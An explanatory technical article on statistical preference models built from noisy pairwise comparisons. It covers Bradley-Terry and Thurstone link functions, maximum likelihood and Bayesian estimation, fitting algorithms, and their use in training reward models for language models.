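# Maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation of preference models from noisy human comparisons, and the role of the link function

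## What is a preference model, and what does the link function do in it?

A preference model is a statistical model that turns comparisons between options into a numerical score for each option. The options can be chess players, soft drinks, universities or, in much recent work, answers from a language model. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people find it easier to choose between two things than to rank a long list. The model has to allow for noise in these choices.

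Someone who reads two answers to the same question, A and B, and picks A may well pick B a few days later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often this happens with chatbot answers. Ten participants rejudged 75 pairs after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 51 of them (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it only slightly better, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but the difference is what one would expect if people mostly reverse close calls. Ratings can be inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found an annotator who gave the same neutral chatbot reply, to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model, scores of both 87 and 54. The study was looking for such inconsistencies, so this case shows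 that they occur but is little evidence of how often.

A preference model deals with this by predicting the probability of a choice. Each option gets a score, s_A for A and s_B for B, and the model is

P(A chosen over B) = F(s_A − s_B).

The link function F converts a difference in score, which can be any real number, into a probability. F must be increasing, so that a larger lead makes a win more likely. It must also satisfy F(−t) = 1 − F(t), because the person has to pick either A or B, so the probabilities of the two choices add up to one. Setting t = 0 gives F(0) = 1/2, which means that options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. The model is Bradley-Terry if F is the logistic sigmoid, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and Thurstone if F is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians often use "link" for the inverse function, which converts the probability back into the score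 difference. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) writes both models this way, with the logit (the inverse of the logistic sigmoid) for Bradley-Terry and the probit (the inverse of the cumulative normal) for Thurstone. Either function determines the other, so the choice of convention doesn't change the model.

Cattelan analyses a survey that asked 303 students in Vienna to choose between six European universities, two at a time, as a place to spend a semester. A Thurstone model fitted to their answers gives London a score of 0.982 and Paris 0.561, with Stockholm set at zero. The cumulative normal turns the gap of 0.421 into a 66% chance that a student prefers London to Paris. In the raw data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided evenly gives London 199 of 303, which is also 66%.

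For that one pair, the model adds nothing to the raw count, but it helps when it handles all the pairs together. Six universities form 15 pairs, so a table of unrelated probabilities would need 15 numbers, while the model needs five scores besides the zero point. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that n items need n − 1 free scores instead of n(n − 1)/2 free probabilities. The model can also make predictions about pairs that nobody compared. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyses a taste test with 372 judgments on four versions of a product, in which no taster tried the third version against the fourth. The fitted strengths of these two versions, 0.2294 and 0.1431, still imply that about 62% of tasters would prefer the third. That figure depends entirely on comparisons with the other two versions and on the assumed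 form of F.

### Where the link comes from

The usual justification for a link function is a model of noisy judgment, which economists call a random utility model. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that one observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and concluded that the impression an object makes must fluctuate. In modern notation, option A makes the impression s_A + ε_A on a given occasion, where s_A is its score and ε_A is random noise, and option B makes the impression s_B + ε_B. The person picks the option that makes the larger impression.

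A wins when s_A + ε_A > s_B + ε_B, which is equivalent to ε_B − ε_A < s_A − s_B. The probability that A wins is therefore the distribution function of the noise difference ε_B − ε_A, evaluated at s_A − s_B. This distribution function is the link function F. If the two noise terms are independent draws from the same distribution, swapping them doesn't change the distribution of their difference, so the difference is symmetric around zero and F(−t) = 1 − F(t).

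Choosing a link therefore means making an assumption about the distribution of noise that nobody observes directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives the two standard cases: Gaussian noise leads to the Thurstone model, and Gumbel noise leads to Bradley-Terry. The Gumbel distribution is a skewed bell curve used in extreme-value statistics, and the difference between two independent Gumbel draws with the same scale follows a logistic distribution. Other noise distributions give other links, and *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the random-utility model while leaving F completely unknown.

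For a single F to serve every pair, the noise must have the same spread for every option. Thurstone's general law allowed the spread to differ between options and the noise on two options to be correlated. For example, an ambiguous handwriting specimen, which seems good one day and poor the next, could have a wider spread than a plain one. His fifth and simplest case assumed a common spread, and he thought it might do for "rough measurement". Some correlation is harmless. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both specimens, but any equal increase cancels out of the difference between them.

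It also matters whether the noise comes from one person or a group. Thurstone began with one observer judging the same pair many times. He then extended his law to a group of people judging each pair once. He considered this safe if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Data from human feedback usually come from a group. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a separate utility and adds Gumbel noise. A model that gives each answer a single score has to treat lasting disagreement between annotators as part of that noise.

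### What comparisons cannot reveal

The model's probabilities depend only on differences in score, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged, and the zero point is arbitrary. Analysts set it by convention, usually by making the scores sum to zero or by giving one reference option a score of zero, as with Stockholm above. Cattelan points out that two people can therefore make identical choices even though one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. For the same reason, analysts can put results from two separate studies of drinks on one scale only if at least one drink appears in both. Likewise, annotators compare language model answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point.

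The unit of the scores is arbitrary as well. If the noise has scale q, the impression of A is s_A + qε_A, and the probability of choosing A over B is F((s_A − s_B)/q). Doubling q and all the scores leaves this probability unchanged. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) derives this for the logistic link with a noise scale that can vary from prompt to prompt, and concludes that yes-or-no choices identify only the score gap divided by the noise scale. The usual convention sets the scale to one, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) notes for reward models. Thurstone did much the same when he took the spread of one specimen's impressions as his unit.

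A score gap thus measures the difference in quality in units of noise. If a careful group and a hurried group of annotators have the same tastes, but the hurried group is twice as noisy, its fitted gaps will be half as large. A small gap alone therefore cannot show whether the two answers are nearly equal or the annotators were noisy.

### From comparisons to scores

Suppose people compare A and B ten times and A wins seven. If A wins each comparison independently with probability p, the probability of this particular sequence of results is p^7 (1 − p)^3. This expression is called the likelihood when it is treated as a function of p, or of the score gap that determines p. It equals about 0.00098 at p = 0.5, 0.0022 at p = 0.7 and 0.00048 at p = 0.9, and it peaks at p = 0.7. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value that makes the observed data most probable, so here it is the score gap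 for which F gives 0.7.

The size of that gap depends on the link. It is 0.85 with the logistic link and 0.52 with the standard normal. With the normal link in Thurstone's own unit, which is the spread of a single impression rather than the spread of a difference, it is 0.74. All three values fit the same seven wins and give the same predicted 70%.

A Bayesian analysis adds a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst thought about the scores before seeing the comparisons. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total probability is one gives the posterior, the updated distribution. If every p between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after A wins seven of ten comparisons the posterior mean is 0.67, and the posterior probability that A is the better option is about 89%. A prior with the weight of twenty earlier comparisons,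 split evenly, lowers the mean to 0.57. Unlike the maximum likelihood estimate, which is a single number, the posterior includes a measure of uncertainty.

With a single pair, the model cannot be wrong about the probability, because any of these links can reproduce 70%. With a third option, C, it can be. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The score gaps add up, so the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B. The logistic link then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, and the normal link predicts 85%. If the true figure is 75%, both models are misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters gives the true choice probabilities. A link that flattens out sooner could match 75%, so the fault could lie in the link alone. If C instead beats A 70% of the time, any increasing F would require s_A > s_B > s_C > s_A, which is impossible. The fault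 then lies in the whole response model, which is the full set of assumptions about how choices arise from scores.

Analysts can check for this when they have enough data. In Bradley's taste test, tasters preferred the first version to the second in 28 of 140 comparisons, and the model predicted about 24. Across all the pairs, his test statistic was 2.02 on two degrees of freedom, which gives no sign of a poor fit, though a test with so few options can detect only large failures. In his long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. Where it failed, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

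### Origins, and the use in training language models

Thurstone's law of 1927 used normal noise. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version soon afterwards, in a paper on chess tournaments that many authors cite as 1929 but Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, dates to 1928. Zermelo gave each player a positive strength u and set the chance that player r beats player s at u_r/(u_r + u_s). Taking the logarithm of each strength as the score gives the logistic link. He offered no theory of noise and, as Glickman remarks, simply asserted the formula. He estimated the strengths by maximising the probability of the observed results, when maximum likelihood was still a young method, and tried this on the New York tournament of 1924. Few people noticed his work, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived independently at the same model, now called the Bradley-Terry model,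 in 1952. Their data included two judges' verdicts on roast pork from pigs on different diets. Economists took up the random-utility approach. In Access Magazine, Daniel McFadden recalls drawing on Thurstone and later psychologists to build a practical method for studying choices.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, applies this model to text. Annotators mark which of two responses to a prompt they prefer. Developers then use maximum likelihood with the logistic link to train a reward model, usually a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. Because one network scores every response, it can also score responses that no annotator has seen. These scores then serve as rewards for training the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Kruzhilov writes the goal as the average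 reward minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model. The arbitrary unit of the scores matters here, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the trained policy as halving λ. Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the training of the reward model and the policy into one stage.

Anyone who fits a preference model has to choose an estimator, usually maximum likelihood or a Bayesian posterior, and a link function. Developers of reward models mostly use maximum likelihood and the logistic sigmoid out of habit, although neither Zermelo's formula nor the convenience of Gumbel noise is evidence about how annotators choose.

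## How do the logistic, normal and other links differ, and can data tell them apart?

The logistic, normal and other links differ in how quickly the probability of winning approaches 1 as an option's lead in score grows. They give almost the same predictions for pairs that people split 60–40. Their predictions differ much more for pairs where one option nearly always wins, but even with such pairs it can take thousands of comparisons to tell which link fits better.

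### Where each link comes from

The logistic link follows from Gumbel noise. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a proof that he credits to Holman and Marley. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time E, so option A makes the larger impression when s_A − log E_A > s_B − log E_B, or equivalently when E_A/e^(s_A) < E_B/e^(s_B). The two sides of this last inequality are exponential waiting times with rates e^(s_A) and e^(s_B). The probability that A's time is shorter is A's share of the total rate, e^(s_A)/(e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)), and dividing top and bottom by e^(s_A) gives 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

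The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. His choice axiom requires the odds of choosing A rather than B to stay the same whatever other options are available. Each option then has a positive weight, and the chance of choosing it from any set is its weight divided by the total weight of the set. With two options and weights e^s, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For pairs, the axiom means that odds multiply. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A is a 6-to-1 favourite over C.

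Hamilton and colleagues collect several more derivations of the logistic link. One, due to Bühlmann and Huber, requires that the options' win totals contain all the information in the data about the scores. Only the logistic link meets this requirement. The requirement is convenient for statisticians, but annotators have no reason to choose in a way that meets it.

Yellott asked whether Gumbel noise is the only noise that leads to the logistic link. For pairs it isn't, because the difference between two draws from certain other, very contrived distributions is also logistic. Pairwise comparisons can therefore support a logistic link without supporting the assumption of Gumbel noise. If people also choose among three options, Gumbel is the only possibility, provided that the noise terms are independent draws from one distribution. Yellott conjectured that choices among three options would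 determine the noise distribution in every such model. He later found a counterexample, but the Gumbel result still holds.

He also found a simple property that only Gumbel noise guarantees in this class of models. Suppose someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not change. With Gumbel noise it doesn't, but with independent normal noise on every cup and glass, the extra copies would make the favourite drink more likely to be chosen.

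*How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) derives the normal link. The difference between two normal impressions is normal, with mean s_A − s_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B, where ρ is the correlation between them. The probability that the difference is positive is Φ((s_A − s_B)/σ_AB), where Φ is the cumulative normal and σ_AB is the square root of that variance. Setting both variances to one half and ρ to zero gives Φ(s_A − s_B). In this case the noise distribution can be inferred from the link, because a 1936 theorem of Cramér's, cited by Yellott, shows that the difference between two independent variables can be normal only if both of them are.

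Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological interpretation of the two models that Thompson and Singh proposed in 1967, in which an impression consists of many small independent signals. If the person adds or averages the signals, the result is approximately normal, which leads to Thurstone's model. If only the strongest signal counts, extreme-value theory gives a Gumbel, Weibull or Fréchet distribution, and all three lead to Bradley-Terry. On this account, the normal link would fit a reader who weighs everything in an answer, and the logistic link would fit one who reacts to its most striking feature.

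The two models are also the ends of a single family. *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) compares gamma variables, which can represent the time each player in a game takes to score r points. When r = 1, the first point wins and the model is Bradley-Terry. As r grows without limit, the model approaches Thurstone's.

Other links have less familiar origins:

- **Laplace.** Exponential noise gives F(t) = 1 − ½e^(−t) for t ≥ 0. Yellott shows that a model published by Dawkins in 1969 reduces to this link for pairs. In it, a fluctuating level of excitation has to pass an option's threshold before the person will choose that option.
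- **Cauchy.** Cauchy noise has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite, and it gives F(t) = ½ + arctan(t)/π. Aslam, Gilani and colleagues (2012) credit Abbas and Aslam with a paired-comparison model of this kind in 2009.
- **Linear.** F(t) = ½ + t, for t between −½ and ½. Battey, Cox and Jackson, in *On the Linear in Probability Model for Binary Data*, discuss the general case, where the attraction is that analysts can use simple least squares and sometimes read the parameters directly as changes in probability. The usual noise story can't produce this link. The noise difference would have to be uniform, and the difference between two independent draws from one distribution never is.

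A lapse rate can be added to any of these links. If a person answers at random in a fraction λ of cases, the probability of choosing A becomes λ/2 + (1 − λ)F(s_A − s_B). Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early study of training from human comparisons, assumed a logistic link with 10% random answers, which keeps the probability between 0.05 and 0.95. They reasoned that people make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. The lapse rate also limits the influence of a single mistake. If A leads B by 7 units and the annotator picks B, the plain logistic link gives that answer a probability of 0.0009, which lowers the log-likelihood by 7.0. With the lapse rate, the log-likelihood falls by only 3.0.

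### A chain of three options

Since each link has its own unit, comparing them directly can mislead. A chain of three options avoids the problem. If A's record against B and B's record against C are known, the model must predict

P(A over C) = F(F⁻¹(P(A over B)) + F⁻¹(P(B over C))).

The formula converts probabilities into score gaps and back, so any change of unit cancels. Yellott proves that two links of this kind with the same chain formula differ at most in their unit, so the formula contains everything we can learn about the shape of F from pair comparisons. The table gives the predicted P(A over C) when both steps of the chain have the same probability.

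| Link | Both steps 60% | Both steps 70% | Both steps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.694 | 0.853 | 0.995 |
| Logistic | 0.692 | 0.845 | 0.988 |
| Logistic with 10% lapses | 0.691 | 0.834 | 0.947 |
| Laplace | 0.680 | 0.820 | 0.980 |
| Cauchy | 0.683 | 0.808 | 0.949 |
| Linear | 0.700 | 0.900 | impossible (1.3) |

At 60%, all six predictions lie within two percentage points of each other. At 90%, the linear link gives a probability above 1, and the other links give substantially different rates for C beating A: about 5 times in 1,000 under the normal link, 12 under the logistic and 51 under the Cauchy. Stern's family gives predictions between those in the first two rows. For example, a race to two points gives 0.849 at 70% and 0.991 at 90%.

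The Cauchy link and the logistic link with lapses give almost the same result at 90%, although one describes very erratic impressions and the other occasional carelessness. They differ at 70%. None of the six links comes near the 75% that the previous section considered for a 70% chain. A logistic link could produce that figure only if about 48% of the answers were random.

### How much data it takes

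After rescaling, the logistic and normal curves nearly coincide everywhere. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives about 1.7 as the best conversion factor, and finds that the Cauchy curve stays much further from the logistic whatever factor is used. In a simulated example with 100 observations from a logistic model, the logistic, normal, Cauchy and linear fits gave quite different coefficients but very similar predictions. Feiveson (2010), in *probit vs. logit*, finds the largest gap between the rescaled curves about two units from the centre, where the normal gives 0.979 and the logistic 0.970. A standard power calculation suggests that telling these two probabilities apart would take roughly 2,500 comparisons at exactly that point.

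Further from the centre, the upset probabilities under the two links differ less in absolute terms but increasingly in relative terms. Three units out, an upset occurs in about one in 740 comparisons under the normal link and one in 165 under the rescaled logistic. Tsukida and Gupta instead match the two curves by variance. They note that Bradley-Terry then gives slightly smaller score gaps than Thurstone for close pairs and slightly larger ones for lopsided pairs. In their units, a 70% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.47 under the logistic link and 0.52 under the normal, while a 99% preference corresponds to gaps of 2.53 and 2.33, respectively.

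In practice nobody knows the score gaps beforehand, which makes it harder to tell the links apart. Suppose the normal link is true, A beats B 70% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. An analyst who tests the logistic prediction for A against C at the 5% level needs about 35,000 comparisons of each of the three pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. If both rates are 90%, about 2,000 comparisons of each pair are enough. A Cauchy link is easier to detect, requiring about 2,000 comparisons per pair at 70% and a few hundred at 90%.

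In the survey of Vienna students that Cattelan analyses, 65.7% preferred London to Paris and 71.9% preferred Paris to Stockholm, with undecided answers split evenly. From these figures, the logistic link predicts that 83.1% should prefer London to Stockholm, the normal 83.8%, the Cauchy 79.8% and the linear 87.6%. The actual share was 85.6%. If the answers are treated as independent, the difference between a predicted and actual share has a standard error of about three or four percentage points. The Cauchy prediction is therefore about two standard errors too low, and the other three fit well. Even with 303 people judging each pair, these comparisons can't distinguish the linear link from the logistic.

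Other evidence supports this. Yellott mentions that the logistic, normal and Laplace links all give very good fits to a large body of comparison data reported by Dawkins. Hamilton and colleagues report that fitted Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are usually very similar, citing Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) and a 1967 paper by Chambers and Cox. "Linear" in Stern's title covers every model that applies some function F to a difference in score, even if F is not a straight line.

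Formal tests help only a little in telling the logistic and normal models apart. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, reviews two attempts for yes-or-no outcomes in general. Chambers and Cox took the logistic model as the null hypothesis and looked for the most powerful test against the normal, then swapped the two. In their simulations, the tests needed relatively large samples to have much power. Chen and Tsurumi (2010) tried five criteria for ranking the two models, and none worked well when the outcomes were evenly split between yes and no. When the split was uneven, two of the criteria worked well, but only with samples of at least 1,000. One of these was the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a high likelihood and penalises extra parameters. The logistic and normal models have the same number of parameters, so using it means choosing the one with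 the higher likelihood.

The advice about uneven splits has to be adapted for comparison data, because which option counts as "first" is arbitrary and an analyst can make the overall split as even or uneven as they like by relabelling. The relevant quantity is presumably the number of individual pairs that are lopsided.

Another approach is to fit each model to part of the data and score its predictions on the rest. Accuracy, the share of held-out choices in which the higher-scored option wins, is useless here, because with the same scores every link predicts the same winner. Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, does depend on the link, but only slightly. In the 70% chain, when the true link is normal, the normal link's log loss is lower than the logistic's by 0.00025 per comparison of A and C, while the difference for a single answer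 has a standard deviation of about 0.022. It would take about 30,000 held-out comparisons for the advantage to reach two standard errors.

Lopsided pairs are thus the most informative about the link, but careless answers also distort their results the most. A normal link with 1.6% random answers predicts 0.988 for the 90% chain, the same as a logistic link with none. An analyst who finds more upsets than the normal link predicts can't tell from the upset rate alone whether the noise has heavier tails or a few annotators weren't paying attention.

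### Strong preferences and fragile predictions

The tails also affect predictions for pairs that nobody compared. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, start from the chain formula and ask how much P(A over C) changes when P(A over B) changes slightly and P(B over C) stays fixed. Differentiating the formula gives the rate of change as

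F′(s_A − s_C) / F′(s_A − s_B),

where F′ is the slope of the link. When A nearly always beats B, the gap s_A − s_B lies far out in the tail, where the slope is close to zero. If A and C have similar scores, s_A − s_C lies near the centre, where the link is steep. The ratio is then large, and for any link whose slope fades to nothing in the tails it can exceed any limit.

Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If P(A over B) is 0.99 and P(B over C) is 0.01, the odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so P(A over C) is 0.50. If P(A over B) drops to 0.98, its odds fall to 49 to 1 and P(A over C) falls to about 0.33. Xu and Kankanhalli give a more extreme example. With P(B over C) at 0.02, they compare a model that has learned P(A over B) = 0.9999 with one that has learned 0.9801. Their formula gives 0.995 and 0.50 for P(A over C), although the paper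 prints 0.96 for the first.

In these examples A and C are both far better than B, so the model's prediction for A against C depends on how strongly each is preferred to a poor option. One strong preference alone does not make the prediction this sensitive. If P(B over C) is 0.5, the rate of change under Bradley-Terry never rises much above 1, however close P(A over B) gets to certainty. By Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, the rate exceeds 2 in about 7% of all combinations of the two probabilities, and exceeds 10 in about 0.3%. Those shares would be higher in a data set with many easy comparisons.

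The other links have the same problem to very different degrees. The same drop from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers P(A over C) from 0.50 to 0.39 under the normal link, 0.25 under the Laplace and 0.02 under the Cauchy. Heavier tails make the problem worse because they put more distance between one extreme probability and the next. Under the Cauchy link, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a gap of 16 units and 0.99 to a gap of 32. Under the linear link, P(A over C) falls only to 0.49 because the slope is constant, but this link can't represent a chain of strong preferences.

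The sensitivity also remains with a lapse rate, but it moves inward to the edge of the range of probabilities that the lapses allow. With 10% random answers and a logistic link, suppose P(A over B) is 0.94 and P(B over C) is 0.06. Lowering P(A over B) to 0.93 reduces P(A over C) from 0.50 to 0.35.

This fragility comes partly from a lack of information. If A beats B in 99 of 100 comparisons, one different answer makes it 98, and the data contain little else about how A compares with C. Xu and Kankanhalli see a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and making stable predictions elsewhere. They suggest asking people to rank three or more options at once, because under the extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings, the probability of a full ranking is sensitive in a smaller region. This somewhat overstates the advantage of rankings, because the pairwise probabilities in the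 extended model still follow Bradley-Terry. P(A over C) therefore depends on the other two pairwise probabilities exactly as before. Rankings help in practice because they compare A and C directly.

To see whether language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each data set, the first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. How often the second beat the third varied between data sets, from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. Xu and Kankanhalli then asked each trained model 200 times to choose between the first and third animals. Comparatively small changes in the training data moved the models from almost never choosing the first animal to almost always choosing it. Bradley-Terry predicts such a jump at the start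 of the range, because if the second animal beats the third just 5% of the time, the first should beat the third 84% of the time. Some of the jumps occurred elsewhere, which they tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

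## How does maximum likelihood estimate the scores, and when does it fail?

With the logistic link, the maximum likelihood scores are the ones that make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. The method fails when an option, or a group of options, has won or lost every comparison with the rest, because the best-fitting score gap is then infinite. With little data, it also tends to exaggerate the gaps between options.

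### The likelihood equations

Suppose A beats B in w_AB of their n_AB comparisons. If the choices are independent, their probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(s) = Σ [w_AB log F(s_A − s_B) + w_BA log F(s_B − s_A)],

with one bracket for each pair that people compared. At the maximum, the derivative of ℓ with respect to every score is zero. Each win over B adds F′/F to the derivative for s_A, and each loss subtracts F′/(1 − F), with both evaluated at the gap s_A − s_B. Over a common denominator, these terms give

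Σ_B h(s_A − s_B) [w_AB − n_AB F(s_A − s_B)] = 0, where h(t) = F′(t) / (F(t)(1 − F(t))).

The sum runs over A's opponents. The square bracket contains A's actual wins over B minus its expected wins, and the weight h depends on the link. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) gives an equation of this form for yes-or-no data in general.

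For the logistic link F′ = F(1 − F), so h is always 1 and the equation becomes

w_A = Σ_B n_AB F(s_A − s_B).

The left side is A's total number of wins, and the right side is the expected number under the model. The equation uses only this total, not the results of individual pairs. For example, suppose people compare each pair of three options ten times. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 7 times and A beats C 8 times, so the win totals are 15, 10 and 5. The fitted logistic model gives A a 68% chance of beating B and an 82% chance of beating C, or 15 expected wins in its 20 comparisons. If the three results were 8, 8 and 7 instead, the totals would be the same, and so would the fitted scores.

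The logistic link is the only one for which win totals contain all the information about the scores, and Hamilton and colleagues give a short proof. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results still leaves each option with one win from the cycle. If win totals contain all the information, the likelihood therefore cannot change, so the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. The odds of A over C then equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

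The logistic link matches expected wins to actual wins, which some people see as a reason to prefer it. Hamilton and colleagues quote an argument that it would be strange to claim, from the results alone, that a team should have expected to win more often than it did. They reply that this overlooks the bias that can arise in a finite sample. For example, few people would expect a team with a perfect record so far never to lose.

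With other links, h varies with the gap, so the estimates depend on which comparisons an option won. In the example above, switching from the first set of results to the second changes the normal link's fitted probabilities by less than half a percentage point. The Cauchy link's fitted probabilities change more, from 70% to 72% for A over B and from 80% to 83% for A over C. After the switch, A's expected number of wins under the fitted Cauchy model is 15.5, but A won 15.

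The links differ most in how they treat upsets. Under the logistic link, a loss by a 99% favourite contributes twice as much to the derivative of the log-likelihood as a loss between equals. It contributes 3.3 times as much under the normal link and only 0.05 times as much under the Cauchy link. One careless answer about an obvious pair can therefore shift a Thurstone (normal-link) fit noticeably while hardly affecting a Cauchy fit.

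### Why the logistic and normal links are easy to fit

A function is concave if its graph never bends upwards. For the logistic link, the second derivative of log F is −F(1 − F), which is always negative, so log F is concave. Log F is also concave for the normal link. The log-likelihood is a sum of terms, each of which is log F applied to a difference in scores, so it is concave too. It therefore has no lower peaks where an algorithm could get stuck.

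The Cauchy link lacks this guarantee. For large negative t, F(t) is close to 1/(π|t|), so log F is close to −log(π|t|), which is convex. Suppose earlier data have fixed the scores of A and B so that A beats B 99% of the time, and C then wins five of ten comparisons against each of them. Under the logistic link, the best score for C is halfway between the two, where the log-likelihood is −24.9. Under the Cauchy link, the log-likelihood is −39.3 at the halfway point but about −30.0 at A's score or B's. It has two equally high peaks, one near each of these scores, and which one an algorithm finds depends on where it starts.

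Adding a lapse rate to protect against careless answers also makes the log-likelihood non-concave, so the model is harder to fit. With 10% random answers, the log-likelihood of a surprising answer levels off at log 0.05 instead of falling without limit, and a curve that levels off this way must bend upwards somewhere.

### Fitting three options step by step

Even with the logistic link, the equations for three or more options generally have to be solved numerically. Zermelo's method uses the strengths u = e^s. Since F(s_A − s_B) = u_A/(u_A + u_B), the equation for A can be rearranged as

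u_A = w_A / Σ_B [n_AB/(u_A + u_B)].

The method computes a new u_A by putting the current strengths into the right side, does the same for the other options, and repeats. In the first example above, all three strengths can start at 1. A then becomes 15/(10/2 + 10/2) = 1.5, B becomes 1.0, and C becomes 0.5. In the second round, A becomes 15/(10/2.5 + 10/2.0) = 1.67 and B becomes 10/(10/2.5 + 10/1.5) = 0.94. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the table rescales them to keep B at 1.

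| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.94 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 2.13 | 1 | 0.47 |

The strengths settle at 2.13, 1 and 0.47, and their logarithms give scores of 0.76, 0 and −0.76.

Hunter showed in 2004 that Zermelo's method is a minorize-maximize algorithm, which explains why it works. In terms of the strengths, the log-likelihood is the sum of w_A log u_A over the options minus the sum of n_AB log(u_A + u_B) over the pairs. Each term in the second sum contains two strengths, so we can't maximise the log-likelihood for each option separately. A logarithm never rises above its tangent line, so replacing log(u_A + u_B) with its tangent at the current strengths gives a simpler function that equals the log-likelihood there and never exceeds it elsewhere. We can maximise this function for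 each option separately, and its maximum is Zermelo's update. Since the update can't lower the simpler function, it can't lower the log-likelihood either.

The method is reliable but can be slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same equation differently:

u_A = Σ_B [w_AB u_B/(u_A + u_B)] / Σ_B [w_BA/(u_A + u_B)].

On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method took 1,270 iterations on average to reach a set precision, and Newman's took 12. On five real data sets without ties, Newman's method needed 3.4 to 41 times fewer iterations.

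Newman's version requires updating the strengths one at a time. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that it may never converge if all the strengths change at once. For example, suppose there are only two options, and A beats B in seven of ten comparisons. The update sets u_A to 7/3 of u_B and u_B to 3/7 of u_A. If the strengths start equal and both change at once, the ratio of u_A to u_B alternates between 49/9 and 1 forever. Updating A first gives the correct ratio of 7/3 immediately.

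Zermelo's and Newman's updates rely on the algebra of the logistic link. Gradient ascent works with any smooth link and moves each score a small step in the direction given by the derivative of the log-likelihood. With the logistic link, the step after a single comparison is proportional to the actual result (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. Fang and colleagues note that the Elo system, which updates chess ratings after each game, can be read as gradient ascent of this kind. Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, is usually fastest when there are few options, but Newman notes that the computation per step grows with the cube of the number of options.

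### When no finite estimate exists

If A beats B in all ten of their comparisons and there are no other data, the likelihood is F(s_A − s_B)^10. Under the logistic link, it equals 0.28 at a gap of 2, 0.94 at a gap of 5 and 0.9995 at a gap of 10. It keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it, so the estimated gap is infinite and the fitted probability that A wins is 100%. Ten wins are weak evidence that A always wins, since an option that wins 74% of the time has a 5% chance of winning ten in a row.

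Ford (1957) showed that a finite estimate exists if and only if, however the options are split into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other. If one group won every comparison with the other, adding the same amount to every score in the winning group would make those wins more probable and leave all other probabilities unchanged. The likelihood could then always be improved, so no finite estimate would exist. Fang and colleagues cite similar existence results for a broad class of other link functions. With a lapse rate, the condition is no longer sufficient. If 10% of answers are random, the model caps win probabilities at 95%, so an option that wins 97 of 100 comparisons with another gets an infinite estimated lead despite its three losses.

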